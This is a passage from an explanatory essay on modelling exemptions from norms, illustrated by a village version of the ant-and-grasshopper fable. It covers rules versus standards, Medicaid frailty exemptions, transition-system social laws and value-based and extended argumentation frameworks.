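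A list of conditions comes closer to the reason for the exemption, but takes more work to write and maintain. One example is Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. A 2025 law requires many adults aged 19 to 64 to work, volunteer or study from January 2027 to keep their insurance, unless they are exempt. One exempt group is the "medically frail", which includes people with "disabling mental disorders", and each state has to list the diagnoses that qualify. The lists differ, according to *Medical Frailty and Medicaid Work Requirements*, an analysis by the health policy research group KFF. North Carolina's proposed list includes schizophrenia. Michigan's also requires evidence that the person has used treatment services, and Indiana requires additional evidence for every mental health condition. The same patient could therefore be exempt in one state but not in another.

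Lists also leave open whether having a listed condition is enough for an exemption. In June 2026 the federal agency in charge of Medicaid ruled that people in the listed groups must also show that their condition significantly impairs their ability to meet the work requirements. A judge blocked this extra test on 29 October because it went beyond the law, the Associated Press reported in *Judge blocks Trump administration's Medicaid rule forcing sick recipients to prove frailty*. In a rule language, the test adds a single logical condition. Omitting it exempts some people who are ill but could work, while including it requires every seriously ill person to prove a further fact, which some of those who cannot work will fail to do.

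When the village uses certificates, an authority decides the medical question, and the program only has to check whether a certificate exists. New Hampshire combines several kinds of evidence, according to NHPR's *Medical frailty definition expands for Medicaid work requirements* (2026). The state searches its own records for diagnosis codes, prescriptions and equipment such as wheelchairs, and automatically exempts the people it finds. Others can send a statement from themselves or their doctor, including a declaration under penalty of perjury.

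Certificates take time to issue and trouble to obtain, and they fail people who qualify but do not have one. KFF notes that in 2023 about a quarter of adults on Medicaid with a serious mental illness reported no mental health treatment in the past year, so their recent medical records may not show the illness. KFF also cites a study in which one in ten claims to Medicaid managed care plants took more than 128 days to go from treatment to payment. When Arkansas tried a work requirement in 2018, about 18,000 people lost their insurance. Many of them did not know about the rule or found the paperwork too burdensome, according to Money Talks News' *Medicaid Work Requirements Go National*. Healthy people may also obtain certificates they should not have. Eight US states will require documents in 2027 because they think personal declarations invite fraud, IBTimes UK reported in *Federal Judge Deals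 the Trump Administration a Major Blow*.

The modeller must also decide whether a certificate creates an exemption or is only evidence of one. Suppose the village healer certifies a healthy man by mistake in May and discovers the error in September. If the certificate is only evidence, the man was violating N1 all summer, although he has a good excuse. If the certificate creates the exemption, he did not violate N1, but a woman who was too ill to fetch a certificate did.

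The remaining option is a standard left to judgment, such as "nobody has to farm who cannot reasonably be expected to". It covers cases that no list mentioned, such as the farmer with burnt hands and the one with a dying parent. Hart's example is the law of negligence, which requires people to take reasonable care. They must work out what that means in each situation, and a court can correct them. But people may learn only afterwards that they have broken the rule. In the village, a man who stays at home with a bad back could discover in January, when he asks for food, that the others think he should have worked. The village could avoid this by letting people ask for a ruling in spring, but someone would have to hear every case, and two judges might rule differently on the same case.

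Standards are also the hardest to formalize. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that nobody can break down terms such as "reasonable" into well-defined factors, which would mean that no set of rules can replace the judge. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a more modest use of formal methods, in which a program checks that an argument addresses all the required factors in the correct order and that each step follows from the last. The village could require its healer to consider how ill a patient is, how long the illness will last and how heavy the work is. The program could then reject a ruling that skipped one of these factors, but it would not catch a healer who considered them all and judged badly.

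Hart suggests using firm rules where few circumstances would change our minds, as with killing, and standards where circumstances vary too much for us to list in advance. He also describes a compromise in which lawmakers set a broad standard, such as a "fair rate" for an industry, and an agency that knows the industry turns it into specific rules. Following this advice, the village might use an age limit for children, since hardly anyone wants small children in the fields under any circumstances. It could leave illness to a healer who applies a standard and issues certificates. The constable's exemption needs only a record of the appointment.

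### Counts-as rules

All of these methods need rules that connect facts about villagers to the word "exempt". Such rules are a kind of constitutive norm, and the philosopher John Searle gave their general form as "A counts as B in a context C". *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on regulating multi-agent systems, applies them to software. Searle calls A a brute fact if it holds independently of any institution, as a person's age does. B is an institutional fact, and one institutional fact can count as another, so the rules form chains. The village might have these:

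- Being under twelve on the first day of summer counts as being a child.
- A statement signed by the healer counts as a certificate of illness.
- A vote of the council counts as appointment to the office of constable.
- Being a child counts as being exempt from N1, and so does holding a certificate of illness or the office of constable.

N1 then requires everyone to work in summer unless exempt, and its wording never has to change. If the village raises the age limit to fourteen, the modeller edits only the rule about children. Because of the context, the same fact can count differently elsewhere, such as in a neighbouring village or in a rule about who may vote.

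*Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions* (2021) describes two ways designers have used counts-as rules. Some systems map brute facts directly to a verdict, such as counting a certain action as a violation. Others map brute facts to the concepts used in norms, as when sending a message counts as a bid in an auction. The village rules are of the second type, which suits exemptions better because the program can report why someone is exempt. A rule that went straight to the verdict would have to list the grounds of exemption in its definition of a violation.

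Counts-as rules do not remove open texture. In the village, open texture now affects the healer's decision to sign, which the model takes as given.

### How many exemptions the harvest can support

Each definition may seem reasonable on its own, but together they may exempt more people than the village can feed. For example, in a village of 100 with 40 people exempt, the 60 workers harvest two units each, 120 in all, which feeds everyone and leaves 20 for the feast. If a looser definition of illness exempts 12 more people, the remaining 48 workers harvest only 96 units, and four villagers go unfed.

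In general, *w* workers harvest 2*w* units, and a village with *e* exempt members needs *w* + *e* units to feed everybody. (This leaves out violators, whom N2 denies food.) There is enough as long as

2*w* ≥ *w* + *e*, or more simply *w* ≥ *e*.

The exempt cannot outnumber the workers, and if the two groups are equal in size, nothing remains for a feast. Bench-Capon and Modgil observe the same of a society in which the powerful live on the work of the powerless, where "there is no leeway" once the two classes are equal in size. Each villager who moves from work to exemption reduces the surplus by two units, because the village loses the two units that person would have harvested and still has to provide the one they eat. Ten such moves would use up the 20 spare units.

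The limit depends on how much each worker produces. If a worker harvests *h* units, the condition becomes (*h* − 1)*w* ≥ *e*. In a poor year when each worker harvests one and a half units, 60 workers can support only 30 exempt villagers, so a village of 100 would be ten units short. A careful village therefore stays well below the limit. Smith complained that thirty or forty colonists were doing the work while about 150 idled. To feed everyone by their own labour, the workers would each have had to produce enough food for about five to six people.

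The limit is also a reason to treat incapacity and roles separately. The village cannot reduce the number of people who are unable to work, so it has to subtract them from the limit first. If *u* villagers out of *n* are unable to work, at most *n*/2 − *u* others can hold exempt roles. In a village of 100 with 30 unable to work, that allows 20 bards, priests and officials. If an epidemic raises the number unable to work to 45, only five can keep their roles and the other 15 have to farm. Farming has to start in spring, so if the epidemic comes in July, they can't make up the loss until the following year.

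### Age compared with capacity

An age limit wrongly exempts people who can farm but fall outside the working ages, and wrongly obliges people within those ages who cannot farm. The invented figures below describe a village of 100 people, 60 of whom can farm and will do so if the rule obliges them to. The last column assumes that the village tries to feed everybody.

| Who must work | Wrongly exempted | Wrongly obliged | Workers | Harvest | Units left over |
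|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly those who are able | 0 | 0 | 60 | 120 | 20 |
| Ages 12 to 59 | 5 | 8 | 55 | 110 | 10 |
| Ages 15 to 54 | 12 | 6 | 48 | 96 | 4 short |
| Ages 12 to 59 without a certificate of illness | 7 | 1 | 53 | 106 | 6 |

With working ages of 12 to 59, the village grows enough for everyone, but under N2 eight people still get no food because they could not do the work N1 required. Narrowing the ages to 15 to 54 helps only two of them, because most adults who cannot farm are ill rather than old. It also exempts seven more people who could have worked, and the village runs short. Adding a certificate works much better. In the example, the healer correctly certifies seven of the eight and wrongly certifies two healthy people, so the village loses four units of food.

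The village can lose four units when it has ten to spare. If it had started with only fifty workers, the same two mistakes would reduce the harvest from 100 units to 96, and four people would go hungry. That is still fewer than the eight whom N2 would have turned away without the certificates.

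## Exempt agents in a transition system

Once the village has decided who is exempt, the modeller can write the exemptions into a model of what the villagers do. In a transition system, this may only require leaving an action off a list of forbidden ones. But if an exemption can begin or end while the model runs, the model's states have to include it, and the number of possible states can grow more than a hundredfold.

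### The fable as an AATS

The action-based alternating transition system (AATS), which Wooldridge and van der Hoek introduced in 2005, has *n* + 7 components for *n* agents. The right-hand column gives examples from Bench-Capon and Modgil's model of the fable.

| Component | Meaning | In the fable |
|---|---|---|
| *Q* | The states | q1 to q13 |
| *q*₀ | The initial state | q1 |
| *Ag* | The agents | The ant and the grasshopper |
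| *Ac*₁ to *Ac*ₙ | A set of actions for each agent, with no action in two sets | Work, play, ask, give, refuse, eat, feast and die, for each of them |
| ρ | The states in which an agent can perform each action | The ant can give only in q6 |
| τ | The state that a joint action leads to, if that joint action is possible | If the ant works and the grasshopper plays in q1, they reach q6 |
| Φ | The basic facts that can be true or false | "The ant is alive" |
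| π | The facts that are true in each state | In q1 it is summer |

A variant called AATS+V also labels each step with the values it promotes or demotes.

Bench-Capon and Modgil write each state as five digits. These show whether the ant is alive, whether the grasshopper is alive, how much food the ant has (0, 1 or 2 units), how much the grasshopper has, and whether it is summer (1) or winter (0). The model starts in q1, or 11001, a summer in which both are alive and neither has food.

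In q1 the ant and the grasshopper each work or play. If both work, they reach q3 (11220) with two units each, eat and feast, and return to q1. If both play, they reach q2 (11000) and die. If only the ant works, they reach q6 (11200), where the grasshopper can only ask for food and the ant gives or refuses. If the ant gives, they reach q5 (11110) and return to q1. If it refuses, they reach q7, after which the grasshopper dies and the ant carries on alone, choosing between work and play each summer in q9 (10001). The diagram leaves out the case where the ant plays and the grasshopper works, which happens in neither story, so a modeller who wants to exempt the ant has to add it.

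The digits omit some things that exemptions depend on. The grasshopper has no food in q6 because he did not work, but the digits would be the same if a child were in his place. States q6 and q7 also share the digits 11200, although the ant has refused in q7 and has not yet answered in q6. The definition permits this, since π may assign the same facts to several states. But a norm that refers only to the recorded facts will apply in the same way to q6 and q7.

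### Social laws

Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge set out a theory of social laws for AATSs in 2007. A social law pairs an objective, such as "nobody starves", with a behavioural constraint, which lists the states in which each action is forbidden. To apply the law, the modeller removes each action's forbidden states from ρ, which eliminates every transition that uses the action in those states. The law is effective if the objective holds in the remaining system.

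For N1, the constraint forbids the ant from playing in q1 and q9 and the grasshopper from playing in q1. For N2, it forbids the ant from giving in q6. The constraint applies to actions because no agent controls which state comes next. As Bench-Capon says of the two trains, entering the tunnel is often harmless, but a driver cannot be sure beforehand, so the norm has to forbid entry unless the other train is away.

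If a child replaces the grasshopper, the modeller can exempt the child from N1 by leaving the child's play off the list. This is possible because the agents' action sets do not overlap, so the ant's play and the child's play are separate actions. To make feeding the child a duty, the modeller also takes the ant's giving off the list and forbids the ant to refuse in q6, which leaves only paths on which both of them live.

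Obligations take more work than prohibitions in this format, because the modeller has to delete every alternative to the required action. Bench-Capon gives the example of an agent with five actions, four of which must be deleted. Joint actions increase the number of deletions. If ten villagers each work or play, a summer has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint actions, and obliging one villager to work means deleting half of them.

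A model of a ten-person village also needs a separate giving action for each recipient, since a ban on giving would otherwise cover giving to the child as well as to the idler. Each villager has nine possible recipients, so there are 90 giving actions. If three villagers are exempt, the list of banned actions omits the 27 that feed them.

Even then, the law cannot require that somebody feed the child, because it bans actions one agent at a time. If it bans all seven farmers from refusing the child, the child receives seven units and nothing is left for the sick adult and the constable. If it lets each farmer refuse, all seven may refuse. The village wants to exclude only the case where all seven refuse, and no list of individual bans can do that. The village could instead assign a particular farmer to each exempt villager, or appoint an official to distribute the food.

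*I Would If I Could* (2026) compares the 2007 version with a later one by Galimullin and Kuijer, in which the modeller writes a formula for when an agent may perform an action. If the formula for the ant's play is "the ant is sick", the ant may play only in states where it is sick. If there is no formula, the agent may always perform the action, which suits a permanent exemption. Lists are more flexible, because they can ban an action in one state and allow it in another that no formula distinguishes from it. This flexibility is a risk for exemptions, because a modeller could exempt a villager in one state but not in another, with no recorded difference to justify it.

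### Exemptions that begin and end

None of the five digits changes when the ant falls ill. To exempt the ant only during illness, the modeller has to split q1 into separate states for a healthy ant and a sick one.

The model also needs transitions between these states. Every transition in an AATS results from the agents' actions, but the ant does not choose to fall ill. Modellers often add an extra agent called Nature for such events. Bench-Capon and Modgil mention this device in a traffic example, where a driver who mounts the pavement may or may not hit a pedestrian. In the village, Nature's action each spring would determine whether the ant, the grasshopper, both or neither fell ill, so the single transition from q5 back to q1 would become four alternative transitions.

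N2 applies in winter, but whether the farmers may feed someone depends on that person's health the previous summer. A villager who was ill in July may have recovered by January, so the winter state also has to record who was exempt in the summer.

Bench-Capon and Modgil meet the same problem when they soften N2. To combine justice with mercy, they consider a norm that allows the ant to give food only once, perhaps with a duty to meet the first request. In their diagram, the first gift leads from q6 through q5 back to q1. A second gift would use the same transition, so deleting that transition would ban both gifts. They therefore propose adding a term to the state to record violations. The first gift then leads to a second copy of q1, in which the grasshopper has used up his allowance. The term must record violations rather than gifts, because otherwise a meal during illness would use up the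 allowance.

### What the extra facts cost

The fable's five digits allow 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. If the modeller adds three ages (child, adult and old), two health conditions and two offices (constable or none), each villager has one of 12 statuses, and two villagers have 144 combinations of statuses.

| What the state records | Possible combinations |
|---|---|
| The fable's five digits | 72 |
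| The digits, plus age, health and office for each villager | 10,368 |
| All of these, plus whether each was exempt last summer | 41,472 |
| All of these, plus whether each has already violated N1 | 165,888 |

These figures are upper limits. The published diagram has 13 states and only ten different combinations of digits, since many of the 72, such as a dead villager with food, make no sense. A program that explores only the states reachable from q1 will skip these impossible combinations. Large models are still a problem. For a village of ten, the fable's digits alone allow about 121 million combinations, and adding the 12 statuses raises this to about 7.5 quintillion.

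A model can keep facts that stay the same throughout a run outside its state, as parameters. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) similarly separates the static properties of a situation from its changing state and uses both to determine which norms apply. With age, health and office as parameters, the two-villager model again has 72 combinations. Checking all 144 settings would cover 144 × 72 = 10,368 combinations, as many as before. But a modeller who already knows who is a child and who is the constable needs to check only one setting.

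Illness can't be a parameter if villagers may fall ill or recover during the run. The modeller can put health in the state, which gives 288 combinations, and keep age and office as parameters. This works for a model of one year. In a model of ten summers, a fixed age parameter would leave an eight-year-old still exempt at seventeen, so age would have to go into the state as well.

### Models without individual villagers

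Another way to shrink a model is to merge agents. Bench-Capon lets one eastbound train represent all eastbound trains, because all that matters is whether trains are waiting in both directions at the same time. Villagers are harder to merge if some of them are exempt.

Bench-Capon and Modgil draw two smaller versions of the fable. The individual view has only one villager and records whether that villager is alive, how much food they have and the season. A villager who plays reaches winter without food, then either receives some or dies. Nothing in the model determines which, because it contains nobody else. It also has only one play action, so deleting it would oblige everyone to work. Adding a digit for health would allow the modeller to exempt the sick as a group, but not to require anyone to feed them, because the giver and the recipient never appear together.

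The community view records the number of people alive, the total amount of food and the season. Its actions include "all work", "all play" and "some work". "Some work" covers both a summer in which only the child plays and one in which only the grasshopper plays. Exempting the child therefore requires allowing "some work", which also permits the grasshopper's idleness.

Bench-Capon and Modgil use these views because a model without identities suits the device they borrow from Rawls. The same anonymity makes it impossible to exempt a particular villager. The community view is still useful for checking whether the harvest can support a given number of exemptions, since that depends only on how many people work.

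### Marking violations

A modeller can also keep every transition and mark the ones that break a norm. In an AATS, the modeller also has to specify which agent broke it. If both villagers play while the ant is sick, the grasshopper violates the norm and the ant is permitted to rest, all in the same joint action.

Oren, in *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning*, builds a system of this kind on an AATS. Each obligation has a target, who must fulfil it, and a creditor, who wants it fulfilled. For N1, the target is a villager and the creditor is the village. Let *x* mean that the villager has grown food and *d* that summer has ended. *P* means that the village has released the villager from growing food, and *V* marks a violation. Leaving out the labels for target and creditor, the obligation is:

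A[(¬*V* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*x*) U ((*x* ∧ ¬*V*) ∨ (*d* ∧ ¬*x* ∧ *P* ∧ ¬*V*) ∨ (*d* ∧ ¬*x* ∧ ¬*P* ∧ *V*))]

A means "on every path" and U means "until". There is no violation while summer lasts. If the villager grows food in time, there is none afterwards either. If summer ends and the villager has grown nothing, a violation occurs unless the village has given permission. In deontic logic terms, the permission derogates from the obligation. The obligation still exists, but failing to fulfil it is not a violation.

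Oren defines a permission as holding until its deadline, which leaves open whether it holds at the deadline itself. If the sick adult's permission and the duty to work both expire when summer ends, the formulas allow a violation at that moment. The permission should therefore last at least one step longer than the duty.

Under the formula, a permission that ended before the deadline also has no effect. This makes no difference in the fable, where summer is a single step, but it would matter if the modeller divided summer into weeks and granted permission only while a villager was ill. A farmer who was ill until the last week, and then had no time to grow anything, would violate N1, while a healthy idler who fell ill in the last week would not. Oren's other type of obligation, a maintenance obligation, avoids this because it requires something to be true at every moment until the deadline,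 except when there is permission at that moment. N1 would then require villagers to work every week they are well.

N2 is easy to express in this system because a violation can trigger a further obligation. If the grasshopper violates N1, the ant must refuse him food until winter ends. The sick adult's permission prevents the violation, so N2 never applies and the modeller does not have to write the exemption twice. The modeller still needs a separate rule for the duty to feed exempt villagers.

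Oren's model ranks paths according to what the agents want. A creditor prefers paths without a violation to paths with one, but does not rank one idle summer above twenty. Permissions remove violations from a path without making anyone prefer it, as Oren's main example shows. An employee can go to work or visit her ill mother in hospital, and her boss can fire her or keep her. The boss has a duty not to fire her but has permission to if she stays away from work. If the employee ranks the visit above her job, the model selects the path where she visits her mother and keeps her job. Oren calls this result odd and gets it because the boss has permission to fire her but no stated wish to do so. Once Oren adds that wish, the employee loses her job. Similarly, the sick adult's permission to rest doesn't mean that they will rest. To predict whether they will, the modeller has to add their preferences.

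Permissions can also keep the model smaller. With one creditor and one norm, each villager needs only one yes-or-no fact, which records whether the village has released them. For two villagers, this raises the number of combinations from 72 to 288, while recording the full set of ages, conditions and offices would raise it to 10,368. (The violation mark adds none if the other facts determine it.) However, the model then contains no reason for the permission, so something outside it has to decide when the permission should end. Oren compares paths using arguments, whose number can grow exponentially with the size of the AATS, so this part of the method is practical only for small models.

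Modellers can also evaluate norms on whole paths, as *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) does for conditional norms with deadlines and sanctions. The whole path shows whether the ant has fed the same idler twice, so the state does not need an extra term. But an ant deciding what to do in q6 still has to remember the earlier gift.

Marking keeps more information than deletion. The modeller can ignore paths that contain violations to find out what would happen if everyone obeyed, but cannot recover deleted transitions from a reduced diagram. Unlike regimentation, marking leaves forbidden acts available in unforeseen emergencies but does not guarantee that agents will comply. If the village wants to punish violations, the model may also need more states and an agent to do the punishing, as when Bench-Capon adds fines to the train example.

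### When only some villagers comply

In *Robust Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008) study what happens when some agents ignore a norm. In their models only one agent acts at a time, so each transition belongs to a single agent, and a normative system is a set of forbidden transitions. To represent compliance by only the group *C*, they delete the forbidden transitions that belong to members of *C* and keep everyone else's.

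A group is sufficient if the objective holds whenever all its members comply, whatever other agents do. It is necessary if the objective cannot hold unless all its members comply. Ågotnes and colleagues illustrate this with four people who share one printer, two scanners and three computers at a conference:

| Person | Needs |
|---|---|
| *a* | A printer and a computer |
| *b* | A printer and a scanner |
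| *c* | A scanner and a computer |
| *d* | A scanner |

The norm is that anyone who has everything they need must release it on their next turn, and the objective is that everyone keeps getting what they need. Both *a* and *b* must comply, since either could keep the only printer. But their compliance is not enough, because *c* and *d* could each keep a scanner and leave *b* without one. The objective holds if *c* or *d* also complies, so the organizers could exempt either one from the norm, but not both.

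Ågotnes and colleagues define a norm's resilience as the largest number of agents who can ignore it, whoever they are, without defeating the objective. At the conference, resilience is zero because either *a* or *b* could defeat the objective alone. If *a* goes home, the others no longer compete for the printer and resilience rises to one.

Exemptions lower the village's resilience because they leave fewer villagers who can disobey N1 without the harvest falling short. Suppose the objective is to harvest at least ten units, enough for everyone, and each worker harvests two. If all ten villagers were able to farm and N1 applied to all of them, any five workers would be enough, so resilience would be five. With the child, the sick adult and the constable exempt, N1 applies to seven farmers and the village still needs five, so resilience falls to two. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination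 in Stochastic Environments* (2026) extends the study of robustness to settings where outcomes are uncertain, as they are when a harvest may fail.

Checking whether a group is sufficient is easy if the objective requires something to hold on every path, as with the harvest. For other objectives the problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. One reason is that additional compliance can defeat an objective. For example, if the village wanted neighbours to remain able to help someone in need, they could lose that opportunity if everyone worked hard.

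Ågotnes and colleagues also discuss two criteria that Fitoussi and Tennenholtz proposed for choosing between social laws. A law is minimal if it forbids no more than the objective requires, and simple if each agent's permitted actions vary little from state to state. A minimal law cannot have exemptions, because the objective depends on the compliance of everyone the law constrains. N1 can have them because it requires more people to work than the harvest needs. A permanent exemption keeps the law simple, since the exempt villager may play every summer, but an exemption for illness makes it less simple, since a villager may play in some summers and not in others.

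Exemption and non-compliance are easy to confuse in these models because they can produce identical diagrams. The modeller leaves the sick adult's play in place both when N1 does not apply to the sick adult and when it applies but the sick adult ignores it. In a footnote, Ågotnes and colleagues consider a norm that constrains only the agents they can rely on. They prefer a norm for everyone that still works if only those agents comply, because that is the worst case and the result may be better if others comply too. No such improvement is possible when the exempt agent is a child, who cannot farm regardless of what the norm requires.

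To tell exemption from non-compliance, the modeller has to store the norm alongside the diagram, including whom it binds in each state. The farmers need this record in winter, when they decide whom to feed. Slavkovik and colleagues propose a system for managing compliance that first monitors behaviour and then assesses the type of disobedience. The check for exemptions should come between these steps, because an exempt villager has not disobeyed.

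## Exceptions as arguments based on values

A transition system with marked violations can show that the sick adult's rest is not a violation, but not why. If a farmer asks why the sick adult may rest and the grasshopper may not, the modeller has to give a reason that the model doesn't contain. Bench-Capon and Modgil include such reasons in the model by deriving arguments for and against each action from the values it serves. They write N1 as an argument against playing. An exemption is then an argument that stops N1 from counting against a particular villager's rest.

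### From labelled transitions to arguments

An AATS+V adds two components to an AATS, for a total of *n* + 9 with *n* agents. *V* is a set of values, such as life and pleasure. δ takes two states and a value and returns +, – or =, depending on whether the step from the first state to the second promotes the value, demotes it or does neither. In the fable, the values are each villager's life and pleasure. Working demotes the worker's pleasure, playing and feasting promote pleasure, and dying demotes life. If two villagers' work leads from the same state to the same next state, it gets the same label. A modeller who wants to show that work harms the sick therefore needs states that record sickness.

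Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, use a template to turn labelled steps into arguments. One version recommends an action in the current circumstances because it will lead to new circumstances that realise a goal, which will promote a value. A second version recommends an action because it avoids circumstances that would demote a value. For the ant in q1, the action is work, the goal is to have food in winter and the value is life.

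In their 2017 paper, Bench-Capon and Modgil find four arguments in q1:

- Work, because it makes a feast possible later.
- Do not work, because work is unpleasant.
- Play, because play is pleasant.
- Do not play, because you may starve.

The last argument says "may" because the other villager might work and share the food.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon also list 17 critical questions, each of which can be used to attack an argument of this form. One is whether the action is possible. The child cannot work, so the argument that the child should work fails without any need for an exemption. Another is whether the action has a side effect that demotes some other value. The sick adult can raise this question because they could work but would suffer for it. A third is whether the other agent is sure to act as expected. The grasshopper's plan to live on the ant's food is open to this objection because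 it depends on the ant's cooperation.

To keep the diagrams small, Bench-Capon and Modgil reduce the four arguments to two, which I call *Work* (to protect life) and *Play* (for pleasure).

### Which arguments to accept

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced argumentation frameworks in 1995. A framework is a set of arguments together with a record of which attack which, and it ignores what the arguments say. Dunne, Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Computation in Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, give the definitions needed to work out which arguments to accept:

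- A set of arguments is **conflict-free** if no member attacks another.
- An argument is **acceptable** with respect to a set if some member of the set attacks each of its attackers.
- A conflict-free set is **admissible** if all its members are acceptable with respect to it.
- A **preferred extension** is an admissible set that is not part of a larger one.
- The **grounded extension** starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds those that they defend, and continues until there is nothing left to add.

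*Work* and *Play* attack each other, since a villager cannot do both. The preferred extensions are {*Work*} and {*Play*}, and the grounded extension is empty, so the framework does not determine which the villager should do.

A value-based argumentation framework breaks the tie. It assigns a value to each argument and adds an audience, which is a ranking of the values. An attack succeeds unless the attacked argument's value ranks above the attacker's. If life ranks above pleasure, *Play* no longer defeats *Work*, and the only preferred extension is {*Work*}. If pleasure ranks first, *Play* is accepted instead.

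The ranking in such a framework is given, so nobody can argue about it. The modeller could add "life matters more than pleasure" as a further argument that attacks *Play*, but Bench-Capon and Modgil explain why this goes wrong. If a flood covered the fields and defeated *Work*, the added argument would still defeat *Play*, although the villager would have nothing better to do. The preference should only be a reason to deny that *Play* defeats *Work*.

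Modgil's extended argumentation frameworks allow this, because in them an argument can attack an attack. The definitions change as follows:

- An attack **succeeds** relative to a set *S* unless a member of *S* attacks it.
- If one argument attacks another but not the reverse, a conflict-free set may contain both, provided that it also contains an argument that attacks the attack. Two arguments that attack each other can never be in the same conflict-free set.
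- An argument is acceptable with respect to *S* if *S* has a successful counterattack to every successful attack on it, and can defend those counterattacks. To defend one, *S* must successfully attack every argument that attacks it, and must be able to defend these further attacks in the same way.
- If one argument attacks the attack from *A* to *B* and another attacks the attack from *B* to *A*, they express opposite preferences, so they must attack each other.

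Dunne and colleagues call the attacks used in such a defence a reinstatement set. Without this requirement, N1's attack on a sick villager's rest could succeed in a set just because the set omits the argument that the villager is sick.

### The exemption, step by step

The table shows how the arguments, added one at a time, produce the sick adult's exemption. *Life first* attacks the attack from *Play* to *Work*, and *Pleasure first* attacks the attack from *Work* to *Play*. Resting counts as *Play* because the model has only two summer actions.

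| Framework | Preferred extensions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Work* and *Play* | {*Work*}; {*Play*} | No advice |
| Add *Life first* and *Pleasure first* | {*Work*, *Life first*}; {*Play*, *Pleasure first*} | Depends on the villager's ranking |
| Add *N1*, which attacks *Play* | {*N1*, *Work*, *Life first*}; {*N1*, *Work*, *Pleasure first*} | Must work |
| Add *Sick*, which attacks N1's attack on *Play* | {*N1*, *Sick*, *Work*, *Life first*}; {*N1*, *Sick*, *Play*, *Pleasure first*} | Free to choose |
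| Replace *Sick* with *N3*, which attacks both N1's attack on *Play* and *Work* | {*N1*, *N3*, *Play*, *Life first*}; {*N1*, *N3*, *Play*, *Pleasure first*} | Must rest |

In the third row, N1 stands in for the reasoning that led the village to adopt it. Bench-Capon and Modgil take this idea from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that people should reason hard about a new moral problem and then store the answer in a general form for reuse. A villager who puts pleasure first now has an accepted argument only for work. He can still play, because the transition remains in the model, but doing so violates N1.

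The fourth row contains the exemption. *Sick* cancels N1's attack, so the outcome again depends on the villager's own ranking, as in the second row. N1 is in both extensions, so the norm is still in force and a sick adult who rests does not violate it. If *Sick* attacked N1 itself, N1 would drop out of the extensions. In a framework that covers the whole village, this would free the grasshopper from the norm too, because the same N1 attacks his play.

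In *Norms and Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2019) allow only people with good reason to break a norm to attack the norm itself. An example is a driver who mounts the pavement to avoid a crash. The driver violates the norm but has an argument that justifies or excuses the violation. This works in a framework for one person on one occasion, where there is no grasshopper to benefit.

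The exemption does not forbid work, because *Sick* does not attack the argument for *Work*. To forbid it, the village needs a separate norm, which Bench-Capon and Modgil call N3: those incapable of work should not work. They suggest that N3 would show healthy villagers that the sick are not idle by choice. However, a sick adult who helped with the harvest would then violate N3, which the village may not want unless the illness is infectious.

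*Repairing Preference-Based Argumentation Frameworks* objects that extended frameworks, such as value-based ones, return unintended results when they disregard an attack. For example, they can accept two conflicting arguments. This happens in the fourth row, where N1 and *Play* appear together although one attacks the other. The result is right for an exemption, since the norm stands and the villager may rest. It would be harder to defend if the arguments concerned facts, such as whether the villager was ill.

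The grounded extension gives a quick check on the result. It contains *Work* in the third row, neither action in the fourth and *Play* in the fifth. Dunne and colleagues prove that a program can find it in polynomial time, so the check remains practical as frameworks grow. Deciding whether an argument belongs to any admissible set is NP-complete, as it is in Dung's frameworks. Unlike in Dung's frameworks, a preferred extension of an extended framework might not contain the grounded one, so a modeller should check both.

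Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, show how to translate many extended frameworks back into Dung's. The translation replaces N1's attack on *Play* with a chain: N1 attacks "N1 is not acceptable", which attacks "N1 defeats *Play*", which attacks *Play*. *Sick* then makes an ordinary attack on "N1 defeats *Play*". They prove that the translated framework gives the same answers as the original if the arguments can be divided into levels, with ordinary attacks only within a level and attacks on attacks only from the level above. The fourth row meets this condition, but the fifth doesn't, because N3 would have to be on the same level as *Work* to attack it and on the level above to attack N1's attack. The modeller can fix this by splitting N3 into an exemption and a ban on work.

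### The duty to feed the exempt

In the fourth row, a sick adult who puts life first still works. The argument for *Work* is that people without food starve, and exempting the sick from N1 doesn't feed them. This argument loses its basis only if someone is obliged to feed the sick, because resting then no longer risks their lives.

In winter, the farmers choose between *Give*, which protects the sick adult's life, and *Refuse*, which keeps the spare unit for the farmer's feast. N2 attacks *Give*. The sick adult's exemption attacks that attack, which leaves farmers free to give or refuse according to their own rankings. The duty to feed the exempt attacks *Refuse*, so *Give* becomes the only action with an accepted argument. N2 still applies to the grasshopper.

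This also gives permissions a function in a model where every remaining transition already looks permitted. Bench-Capon and Modgil cite simulations in which norms survive only if people also punish those who fail to punish. In a village with this practice, a farmer who fed an idle neighbour would be punished too. Bench-Capon and Modgil think the key role of a permissive exception is to release people from the duty to punish, so here it protects the farmer as well as the sick adult.

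### Obligatory, permitted and forbidden exceptions

A village can require an exception, leave it to its members or forbid it. Bench-Capon and Modgil illustrate these options with support for religion. English law once required people to pay tithes to the church, some churches now pay their ministers from members' subscriptions, and the Soviet Union and China have at times forbidden payments to religious organisations.

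In the framework, these policies differ in what attacks the exception. Nothing attacks an obligatory exception, so every preferred extension contains it. A permitted exception competes with others. If the village can spare only one worker, "the bard is exempt" and "the priest is exempt" attack each other, and the preferred extensions differ on which one they contain. The villagers' values then determine which exemption is accepted. If the village forbids the priest's exemption, the ban attacks the exemption, which does not attack back, so N1's attack on the priest's leisure succeeds again and the priest has to farm.

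The term "obligatory" can be misleading, because an exception that everyone must recognise may still leave the exempt person free to work. In their shorter paper, Bench-Capon and Modgil treat whether the person may work as a separate question, which depends on whether the exception also attacks the action that the norm requires. A priest whose exemption everyone must recognise can still spend the summer working in the fields.

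When one argument attacks an exception, a further argument can restore it. Suppose the village objects to a sick adult's exemption because the adult could have done light work, and the healer replies that the illness was infectious. The reply defeats the objection, so the exemption applies again.

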